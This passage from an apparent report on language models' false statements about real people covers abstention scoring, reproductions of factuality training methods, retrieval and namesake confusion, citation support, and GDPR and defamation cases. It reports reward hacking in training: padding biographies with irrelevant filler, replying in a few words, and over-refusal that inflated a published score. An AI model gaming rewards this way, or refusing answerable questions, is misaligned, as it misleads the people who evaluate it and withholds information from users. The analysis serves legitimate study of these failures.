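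The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still gave many answers that they should have withheld at the stated level of confidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

The experiment shows that open rubrics would favour a technique that scoring by accuracy discourages. It does not show that developers would change their models if benchmarks adopted such rubrics, which is the larger claim by Kalai and colleagues. They also note that users rarely tell a chatbot how harmful an error would be. Lecture notes by Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a wrong birthday, which may do no harm in casual use but a great deal in a hospital that uses it to verify a patient's treatment. A model given only the question "When was X born?" has no information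 about which penalty applies.

### Training for factual accuracy

Developers can also reward a model for factual answers during training. Several research groups have reported gains from this, but each used its own models, data and tests. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt and compared five such methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but did not fully reproduce the published results for any of them.

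To compare the methods, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, and two sets of longer texts, one of them biographies. A program extracted the claims from the biographies and compared them with web search results. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

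| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | Claims per biography | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

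No method was significantly better than the original model overall. FactGRPO and FAITH had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA, but only because they declined to answer less often, and they gave many more wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, their accuracy fell by about 18 and 25 percentage points. FLAME made fewer errors on SimpleQA by declining more often, but its biographies were no more precise.

After the researchers discounted irrelevant claims, two results on biographies were significantly better than the original model's. FAITH had higher precision, with answers of about one sentence or less that averaged 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO raised a score that combines precision with coverage from 0.325 to 0.342, a fraction of the improvement its developers had published.

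### How models exploited the rewards

The rewards explain much of this. With S supported claims out of T in total, the main part of FactGRPO's reward is

S/(1 + T)

A biography with 5 supported claims out of 10 scores 5/11, or 0.455. One with 20 out of 40 has the same precision but scores 20/41, or 0.488, so the reward slightly favours longer text. The reward also gives full credit to true but irrelevant claims, so a biography can score well by adding safe facts about the person's home city. Such filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the amount of it. A separate term was meant to favour relevant answers but had little influence. The other methods that wrote full-length answers produced filler about as often, which suggests that FactGRPO's reward mostly failed to discourage filler rather than causing it.

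FAITH had the opposite fault. The trained model replied in one or two words even when the prompt asked for a biography. Its training examples were short answers to quiz questions, and the reward accepted any reply that appeared within the reference answer, so very short replies were a good strategy.

KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3. That is a sensible incentive for short questions, but it has side effects. When the researchers tried to rebuild the method, some training runs produced a model that refused everything, particularly when they left out a preparatory stage. The model KnowRL's developers released declined most SimpleQA questions, which raised its published score because refusals were not counted.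 For biographies, where there is no single right answer to reward, KnowRL's texts grew longer and less precise.

The negative result has limits. Amatya and colleagues trained one fairly small model, once per method, often for less time than the original developers had. FactGRPO received only a tenth of its published training. The measurements are also rough. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, and on the claims where they agreed with each other, the automated program was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, a larger change than any of the training methods made. The reproduction removes much of the reason to believe the published gains, but it doesn't prove that these methods can't work.

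### Shorter biographies with fewer errors

One training result on biographies, from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), is too large for such measurement problems to explain away. The researchers had each model write ten biographies of each of 7,207 people. They then split the texts into claims, and a classifier used the model's internal states to predict which claims were true. They trained the model on biographies rebuilt from the claims predicted to be true, or on a refusal if no claims were left.

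The test used 932 people who were not in the training set, with their Wikipedia pages as the reference. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023.

| Training data | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Openings of Wikipedia articles | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| The model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
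| The model's own claims, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own claims, filtered by its internal states | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Filtering by internal states worked better than filtering against Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia filter left fewer false claims in the training data. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, can lead to errors elsewhere. Two other models also improved, one from 25.5% to 62.1% and the other from 31.6% to 65.9%.

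Selecting claims at random raised Mistral's precision by 24 points, about half of the total improvement, probably because the model learned to write much less and to decline more. Precision is usually highest at the start of a biography, so a shorter text tends to score better even if the model has learned nothing about its own knowledge. The researchers kept the training texts equally long, so the remaining 23 points came from the filter.

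The new biographies also contain less true information. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives roughly 19 correct and 44 wrong claims per biography before training, and 8 correct and 2 wrong afterwards. That is a clear improvement for someone checking a stranger's background, but a researcher who intends to verify every claim might prefer the longer biographies.

### The cost of declining too often

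A model that declines to answer too readily is of little use, even if everything it says is true. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, training a model to say "I don't know" may teach it to withhold facts it has learned, but training it only on correct answers forces it to guess. Gekhman and colleagues observed both effects in their fine-tuning experiments.

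Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when Kalai and colleagues stated no scoring rule, and 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. By default, it therefore held back nine correct answers per hundred questions.

A consistency check is likely to reject correct answers mostly when the question is about someone with little public coverage. The model has seen few texts about that person, so its answers vary more and fail the check more often. A user who asks about a local official may get no answer even though the model can sometimes produce the correct one. If the system can search for documents, it can look the person up when its answers disagree.

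## Answering from retrieved documents about the person

A model that never learned someone's birthday can give it correctly if it reads a page with the date. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system finds documents, often by searching the web, and then has the model write its answer from them. The system must still find a reliable page, work out which person it describes and copy the fact correctly.

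### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks where Edvin Skarnvall, an invented Swedish heart surgeon, trained. The system first has to decide whether to search the web, and models differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The study left out prompts with personal information, so these figures don't show how often models search when asked about a named person.

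The model then writes a short query, such as "Edvin Skarnvall surgeon training". Nearly 80% of the prompts that Amani and colleagues examined had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. Shortening a question can remove the detail that identifies the person. If the user mentioned Malmö earlier and the query omits it, the search may return pages about another Skarnvall. Models that searched repeatedly tended to add dates, places and names to later queries, often taken from earlier results. This can help the model find the right person, but a detail from a namesake's page would narrow the search to that namesake.

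Next, a search engine ranks the pages. It can match exact words, which suits rare names, or compare numerical representations of meaning, which also finds pages with different wording. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants, combines both rankings by *reciprocal rank fusion*. In the usual version, a page scores 1/(60 + rank) in each ranking, and the system adds the two scores. A page ranked 1st by words and 20th by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.029. A page ranked 3rd by both scores 2/63 = 0.032, so it ranks higher.

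In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), the two models tested often left a page containing the answer unopened, even when it was placed at the top of the search results. In another comparison, showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing pages found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

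The system must also identify which person each page describes. Many systems cut pages into short passages, and a passage that begins "She joined the clinic in 1998" may contain no name. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, found that working out what words like "she" refer to improved both the search and the answers, and that smaller models benefited most.

Even when the search returns the right page, the model can extract the wrong fact, for example by mistaking the year Skarnvall joined a hospital for the year he qualified. It may also add details from parametric memory as it writes. In the answers that Amani and colleagues examined, at least 15–20% of the claims had no support in any page the search returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Finally,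 the model may cite a page that doesn't support the sentence.

Small error rates add up when an answer depends on several steps. Suppose a system has to form a query, find the page, identify the person, extract the fact, write the answer and cite the source, and gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all six right in only about 74% of answers.

Searching still helped most of the models Amani and colleagues tested. They compared answers with and without the web on prompts where the model had chosen to search. Searching raised the average factuality score by 0.5 to 0.7 points for the GPT, Grok and DeepSeek models, but lowered it by 0.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the most.

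### Gains for famous and lesser-known people

In *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on biographies. Their database, AdamDB, covers 4,016,647 people and 595 languages. They selected about 1,650 of these people from different countries, periods and professions, and divided them into three groups by how often their Wikipedia pages were visited.

A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions about each person at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies intellectual tasks as remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating or creating. For example, "When was Albert Einstein born?" tests remembering, while comparing Einstein's contributions with Newton's requires analysing.

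The AdamRAG retrieval system first looks for an exact match in the database. If the match is ambiguous, it collects similar candidates and removes those with a different nationality or a birth date more than 20 years away. It then picks the candidate whose biography is closest in meaning to the question and gives that person's record to the model.

The table shows accuracy on remembering questions. The closed models are GPT-4 and Gemini Flash 2.5, and the open ones are Gemma3-12b-it and Qwen2.5-7b. Each range covers two models, tested in English and in a language of the person's birthplace.

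| Models and people | Without retrieval | With AdamRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, least-viewed people | 63–87% | 95% or more |
| Closed models, most-viewed people | 78–93% | 95% or more |
| Open models, least-viewed people | 19–21% | 87–97% |
| Open models, most-viewed people | 25–46% | 82–96% |

Without retrieval, the open models were about as accurate on the least-viewed people as random guessing would be on five-option questions. Retrieval made them at least as accurate about these people as about famous ones. It helped less when a question needed more than a stored fact. At the creating level, for example, the open models' accuracy on the least-viewed people rose from 14–25% to between 34% and about 77%.

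The test shows what retrieval can do under very good conditions. Everyone in the test was in the database, which includes only people with a known birth date, birthplace and nationality and at least one visit to their English Wikipedia page in 2024. The questions were also based on Wikipedia summaries. Even the least-viewed group was not especially obscure, because the researchers sorted its members into clusters of similar people and chose the most-visited person from each.

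### Two people called Edvin Skarnvall

AdamRAG's filters by nationality and birth date can't separate two Swedes born 15 years apart. Suppose there are two Edvin Skarnvalls. One is the surgeon in Malmö, born in 1959, and the other is a property developer in Gothenburg, born in 1974. A user asks a chatbot who Edvin Skarnvall is, and the search returns a hospital's staff page, a company register and a newspaper report. The chatbot answers:

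"Edvin Skarnvall is a Swedish heart surgeon who has led his department in Malmö since 2005. He has also run a property company since 2009. In 2012, a court convicted him of tax fraud."

| Sentence | Cited source | Person the source describes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgeon, has led his department since 2005 | Hospital staff page | The surgeon |
| Has run a property company since 2009 | Company register | The developer |
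| Convicted of tax fraud in 2012 | Newspaper report | The developer |

Every sentence has a source that reports the same thing about an Edvin Skarnvall, so a grader who compared each claim with its cited page would find a factual precision of 100%. The error is in the words "he" and "him", which combine facts about two men into one biography. They wrongly give the surgeon a criminal record, and a reader who clicks on the citation will find a real conviction under his name.

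The sources contain enough information to prevent this. The newspaper gives the convicted developer's age as 38, so he was born in 1973 or 1974. The staff page shows that the surgeon qualified in 1985, when the developer was about 11. A system that compared such dates before writing would treat the men as different people. Many pages give no age or birth year, though, and a shared name may then be the only link between the pages.

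Merging becomes more likely as a system reads more pages. If two namesakes have the same number of pages and a search returns three at random, all three describe the same person only about a quarter of the time. Real namesakes can be just as different as the two Skarnvalls. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of Billy Preston, the name of both a basketball player and a musician.

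### How well models separate namesakes

AmbigDocs, a 2024 test, contains questions about names that several people or things share, along with documents about each person or thing. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, made it more realistic by adding false and irrelevant documents. Their test, RAMDocs, has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each.

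One question is about Michael Jordan's birth year. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, while a false document gives 1998. A model passes only if it gives every valid answer and no false one.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | One copy of the model per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
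| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Documents helped a lot, but every model still failed about two thirds or more of the questions. Without documents, the models tended to give only one of the valid answers. In the last column, each copy of the model answers from a single document, another copy compares the answers, and the copies can revise them over up to three rounds. This makes a little-known namesake less likely to be left out, because one copy answers from the document about the professor without also seeing the several about the player.

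In a separate test with only true documents, Wang and colleagues supported one valid answer with a single document and raised the number supporting the other from one to three. When all the documents were in one prompt, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 8%, because it increasingly left out the answer with less support. The same bias would harm anyone who shares a name with a celebrity. The models date from 2024, and the questions cover more than people, so newer systems may do better on biographies.

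A chatbot can also ask the user which person they mean. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested this with 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. In each question, the description at one or more steps is ambiguous or contains an error. The most common problem is that several people or things fit the description. A simulated user can supply a clue that resolves the problem.

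| What the model did at an ambiguous step | Average success |
|---|---|
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched more, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

The models chose their own approach, so they may have searched more when a step was harder. The simulated user also always had a useful clue, which a real user may not. Even so, the advantage of asking is large, and it appeared in all nine models compared. But models rarely asked unprompted. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and the most accurate model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, asked 0.84. Reminding the models that a question might be ambiguous raised the average share of correct final answers from 28.6% to 33.7%. *InteractComp* (2025) especially encourages guessing by pairing each correct answer with a more popular alternative that fits the same ambiguous question.

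A system doesn't need to ask which person the user means every time a name is shared. *Time and Space* proposes finding the answer for each candidate and asking only if the answers differ. Both Skarnvalls are Swedish, so a question about nationality needs no clarification, but one about a criminal record does. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) adapts the reply to the number of candidates. With two or three, the system describes each and answers the question for each where possible. With about four to eight, it only lists them. With more, it asks what kind of person or thing the user means.

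### When memory and sources disagree

A model given the correct page may still repeat its own earlier mistake. Pagadala and colleagues collected wrong answers that four open models had given without documents. They put each wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages containing the correct answer. The questions covered many subjects, not just people.

Nvidia's Nemotron was right 16.1 percentage points less often when the conversation included the model's confident wrong answer than when it had the same passages alone. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 12.6 points. When gpt-oss no longer gave the correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the error. Some models could therefore confirm a rumour that a user believes about a neighbour,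 even if the retrieved pages refute it.

A different problem arises when retrieved pages mention a person but don't answer the question, which is likely to be common for people with little public coverage. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, Nemotron still gave a definite answer 98.6% of the time, while Google's Gemma declined 57.8% of the time. If asked for Skarnvall's birthday and given only the hospital's staff page, a model like Nemotron would probably give a date.

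Retrieved documents can be wrong, and a model that always follows them over its memory will repeat their errors. Wang and colleagues also tested models on questions with one correct answer, using a mixture of true and false documents. GPT-4o mini answered 31.0% of the questions correctly from memory and 21.0% with the documents. Qwen2.5 improved from 26.4% to 38.5%, so the effect depends on the model. In another test, Llama received all the documents in one prompt, and its accuracy fell by 46% as the researchers added up to three false documents to two true ones.

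### Whether citations support the claims

A citation is useful only if the cited page supports the claim. In the answers Amani and colleagues checked, the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. Other citations in the same answer supported many more claims. A further 14–53% of claims, depending on the system, had support only in pages the search returned but the answer did not cite. A reader who follows the links would find no evidence for these claims, although some exists. Links to invented pages were rare, at 1–2%.

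Older systems had similar problems. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. In PerplexityAI's 2023 biographies, a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

Citations can nevertheless make an answer more convincing. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people tended to rate correct claims about data as more accurate when they came with citations than with no explanation. That effect is desirable for correct claims, but it would be harmful if it led readers to trust the merged biography of Skarnvall.

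The cited page may itself come from a language model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. About 91% of the responses had citations in the text, with an average of nine each. According to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), the audit's main finding was that AI had generated about 16% of the cited sources. Such a source can be accurate, but it can also contain an invented fact that looks like independent evidence.

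### Records with one identifier per person

A structured database avoids some of these problems by giving each person a separate record and a permanent identifier. Wikidata assigns every entry a number, and ORCID does the same for researchers. If the two Skarnvalls have different numbers, a program can look up the surgeon's birth date by number without reading any prose, so it can't misread a pronoun and attribute the developer's conviction to the surgeon.

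Even without official numbers, a database can distinguish people who share a name. *DeepRefine* (2026), a method for improving a knowledge base, replaces "Ray Taylor" with "Ray Taylor (1888-12-01 to 1952-02-15)". *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) has a model compare a description of the new person with descriptions of existing candidates. The model can answer "none of above", so it doesn't have to choose a candidate when none matches.

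But someone still has to link each question or document to the right identifier, and a wrong link puts all the facts in that document into the wrong record. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) shows how hard this can be. It asked two Claude models to decide whether two researchers were the same person, for 372 pairs with the same surname, first initial and at least two shared co-authors. The models also received the researchers' ORCID status, typical journals and sample titles.

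The models gave the same verdict on only 157 pairs (42%), and for 96 of those the verdict was "unsure". Both models wrongly merged Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, whose given names are clearly different, because they shared co-authors. The pairs were the difficult ones left over after automatic matching, so most researchers are easier to tell apart. A verified ORCID number on every paper would have made the guesswork unnecessary.

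*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* points out that a model connected to a database may still alter the data as it writes, so its answer may not match the record even when it has looked up the right one. Ordinary software can prevent this for dates, places and job titles by copying the database field directly into the answer, but copying a field is not enough to explain why a court acquitted someone.

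### Checking a draft claim by claim

A system can also write a draft first, split it into atomic claims, search for evidence for each one, and then remove or rewrite those without support. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes a method that regenerates unsupported claims until citations back every sentence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a tool that leaves the decision to the reader. It highlights in blue the data behind a correct claim and in red the data that conflict with a claim.

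Checking a draft's claims against the retrieved documents can catch details that the model added from memory, even when it had good documents. Suppose a draft has 16 true claims and 4 false ones. If the checker keeps 95% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, about 15 true claims and 1 false one remain, and the share of claims that are true rises from 80% to 94%.

The checker discards more true claims about someone with few public sources. If it can find evidence for only half of the true claims, it keeps about 8 of them and the same false one. Precision is then 88%, but half of the true information is lost.

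The merged biography of Skarnvall would still pass a simple check, because the claim "Edvin Skarnvall was convicted of tax fraud in 2012" matches the newspaper report word for word. To catch the error, the system must identify the person in every claim, as in "Edvin Skarnvall, the heart surgeon born in 1959, was convicted of tax fraud in 2012." This claim fails because the newspaper report describes a 38-year-old developer.

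Where possible, the checker should also look up each fact without seeing the draft's answer, because the experiments by Pagadala and colleagues suggest that some models tend to keep an answer that is already in their context.

### People without a public record

Retrieval is the most effective way to reduce false facts about people when a correct source exists and clearly identifies its subject, but most people have no such source. AdamDB has about one entry for every 2,000 people alive today, and many of those entries are about people who have died. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) evaluates services for finding people using only publicly available professional information.

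Searching for information about a private person can be worse than not searching. Suppose two men are named Edvin Skarnvall, and ten pages describe one but none describe the other. If a user asks about the second man, every page the system finds will be about the first, and further searches will only find more about him. The system should then report that it found only a namesake, but the tests on ambiguous questions suggest that many models would guess.

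The choice of sources affects the answer even when the person is famous and every page is accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research* (2026) found that retrieval changed the perspective of answers to historical questions, and that the change differed between languages.

False sources are harder to deal with, because a system that follows its documents will repeat their errors. If a newspaper wrongly reports that the surgeon committed fraud and three websites copy the story, a search finds four pages that agree, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The system would have to check the claim against a court record, which may not be online.

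## False statements about real people in deployed products

When researchers test a model, they choose which people to ask about and check the answers against a record. In ordinary use, answers may go unchecked, and a false one can reach a neighbour or employer of the person it describes. Complaints and lawsuits document some of these errors. They concern real people and widely used products, and they can reveal what a company knew. But much of what they contain is allegation, and judges often rule without deciding whether the allegations are true.

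The cases on record can't show how common these errors are. Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million questions a day about named individuals. Chatbots would make 10 false accusations a day if one answer in a million invented a crime, and 1,000 if one in 10,000 did. Either rate could produce the few cases on record, because most people never see what a chatbot writes about them, and few of those who do will hire a lawyer. Public cases also tend to involve accusations of serious crimes, since hardly anyone would sue over a minor error such as a wrong job title.

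### A court reporter described as a criminal

Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. The Decoder's article *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* gives his case as an example of errors that arise when a model confuses people who share a name or misinterprets its sources.

The crimes in Bernklau's case were real, but other people had committed them, so the error is a wrong attribute rather than an invented biography. A court reporter's name appears in many articles about violence or fraud. A model that learns this association but not the reporter's role can name the reporter as the culprit. Models made a similar mistake in the test on scientists when a strong association overrode the fact that decided the question.

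This explanation is plausible but unproven. Copilot may have misread an article it had just retrieved, or it may have relied on associations from training. A record of the pages it retrieved would help show which happened. The cause matters because better reading of sources would fix only the first problem.

### Real family details and an invented murder

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reproduces the answer, which described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said he had murdered them, tried to murder a third son and received a 21-year prison sentence.

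None of this happened, but Holmen does have three sons, the town was right, and he said the age gap was roughly right. These true details could make the invented ones more convincing to anyone who knew the family.

noyb, the digital-rights organisation that took up the case, searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't confuse him with a namesake. Holmen had already asked about his brother in the same chat, and noyb acknowledged to the BBC that such questions could have influenced the answer. noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation, so outsiders can't check whether he had typed any family details himself. noyb said ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off.

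The true details could also have been lucky guesses. Suppose a fifth of Norwegian fathers have three children, and one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim. Three children are all boys about one time in eight. A model that drew details in these proportions would correctly give a man like Holmen three sons and a home in Trondheim about once in 1,000 attempts. Such a match is unlikely for any one person, but many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those whose details happen to match have the most reason to complain.

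noyb claims that other user accounts could produce the same story, but has not published evidence of this. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce it. The failure is weak evidence against noyb's claim, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in the meantime so that it searched the web for information about people. The false accusation is well documented, but its cause remains unknown.

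### The duty of accuracy in European law

noyb, which is based in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which Norway also applies. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are not. Article 16 gives people a right to have false data about themselves corrected, and Article 15 a right to see what data a company holds about them and where it came from.

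The first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date instead of replying that it didn't have the information. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to a reporter that he was the complainant. noyb says OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so, and failed to disclose what data it held about him.

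A wrong birthday would rarely support a defamation claim, since it seldom damages anyone's reputation. The duty of accuracy does not depend on such damage, so if it applies to the output of language models, even an error most readers would consider trivial can break the law.

The second complaint, which noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, concerned Holmen. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on the same accuracy rule. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, fine-tune the model to prevent inaccurate results and pay a fine. It also argues that a notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" does not release a company from its duty to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint related to an earlier version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved accuracy.

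One unsettled question is whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. If a user requests a crime story and supplies a friend's name, the output reads as fiction. The answer about Holmen appeared factual because it replied to a direct question and included his full name and details resembling his life.

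Neither complaint had led to a published decision at the last recorded stage, so the claim that OpenAI broke the law is so far noyb's argument, not an authority's finding. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the birthday case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Irish commission had also taken over the Holmen complaint by June 2025, and noyb still listed that case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

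### Blocking an answer and correcting it

A language model's answer about a person's birth date depends on weights that also affect its answers about other people, so nobody can correct it by changing one field, as they could in a database. OpenAI therefore offered to block information about Schrems instead of correcting it.

A block is software outside the model. It might stop a reply when a name appears in the question or draft answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not filter out the wrong date without blocking everything about Schrems. Blocking a name can also suppress true answers about other people with the same name, and it can miss questions that describe the person without naming them.

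A correction would change what the model tends to write. Further training can do this in principle, since it can add new facts to a model, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that it can also damage old ones. Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of that damage, but they were not correcting single facts in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's 2024 answer is best read as a description of its product's limits, not as proof that correction is impossible.

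The right correction also depends on how the error arose. If ChatGPT gave Schrems a different birthday each time, its weights held no particular false date to remove, and the model needed to either learn the true date or decline to answer. If it always gave the same wrong date, developers could try to change that association.

noyb objects that blocking leaves false data inside the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users. In its view, Holmen could be sure that the accusation was gone only if OpenAI retrained the whole model. That view assumes that the accusation was stored. ChatGPT may have composed the story as it answered, in which case the weights held only tendencies that made such a story likely in that conversation. Outsiders can't examine the weights to find out, and noyb complains that OpenAI does not answer requests for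 access to people's data.

Web search can change a model's answer without changing its weights. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. This protects him as long as the search runs and finds reliable pages about the right man. OpenAI also offers a Privacy Center where people can request corrections or deletions, though submitting a request does not determine which of these methods the company will use.

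### Walters v. OpenAI

American courts have approached the problem through defamation law. A claimant generally must show that a false and damaging statement reached someone else and that the defendant was at fault. Public figures must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably does not protect companies from liability for text that their AI generates. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), by the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, explains why.

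Mark Walters is a radio host and a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that involved the foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link Riehl had given it. After more questions, it described a complaint that accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. The model may have produced his name because of his public connection with the foundation, but the case did not establish this.

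Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it, according to the ABA Journal. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI by *summary judgment*, a decision without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

The judge's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), she considered that ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge ended at a certain date, that OpenAI's terms warned of factual errors, and that Riehl admitted he knew the output was false.

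Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT when OpenAI knew that it would sometimes invent things. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman's account with long quotations from the order, Cason answered that this rule would impose strict liability rather than negligence, because a developer would be liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". On actual malice, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

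Finally, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

The facts were so favourable to OpenAI that the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a reader believed a false accusation and acted on it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. A statement to one person who does not believe it will rarely cause such harm.

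### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI products. They date from August 14 to October 17, 2025, and include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and participation in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) describes the resulting biography as "outrageously false". Google has not argued that the statements are true. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that the company told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce them and had not named anyone who was misled.

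On July 24, 2026, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win, so Adams did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether it can.

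| Issue | Starbuck's allegation | Google's objection | Ruling at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the statements | Google's AI gave a figure of 2,843,917 users, and two people approached him | The AI's figure is unreliable, and he names no recipients | The figure may be right, and he need not give names yet |
| Warnings | None mentioned | Users knew that answers could be wrong | The court needs evidence of which warnings users saw |
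| Notice | Google's legal department received letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025 | He does not state what the letters contained | They may have listed the same statements and reached the people responsible |
| Intent | Google's AI admitted a "deliberate, engineered bias" | Manipulative prompts produced the admission | The court will not disregard it before seeing evidence |
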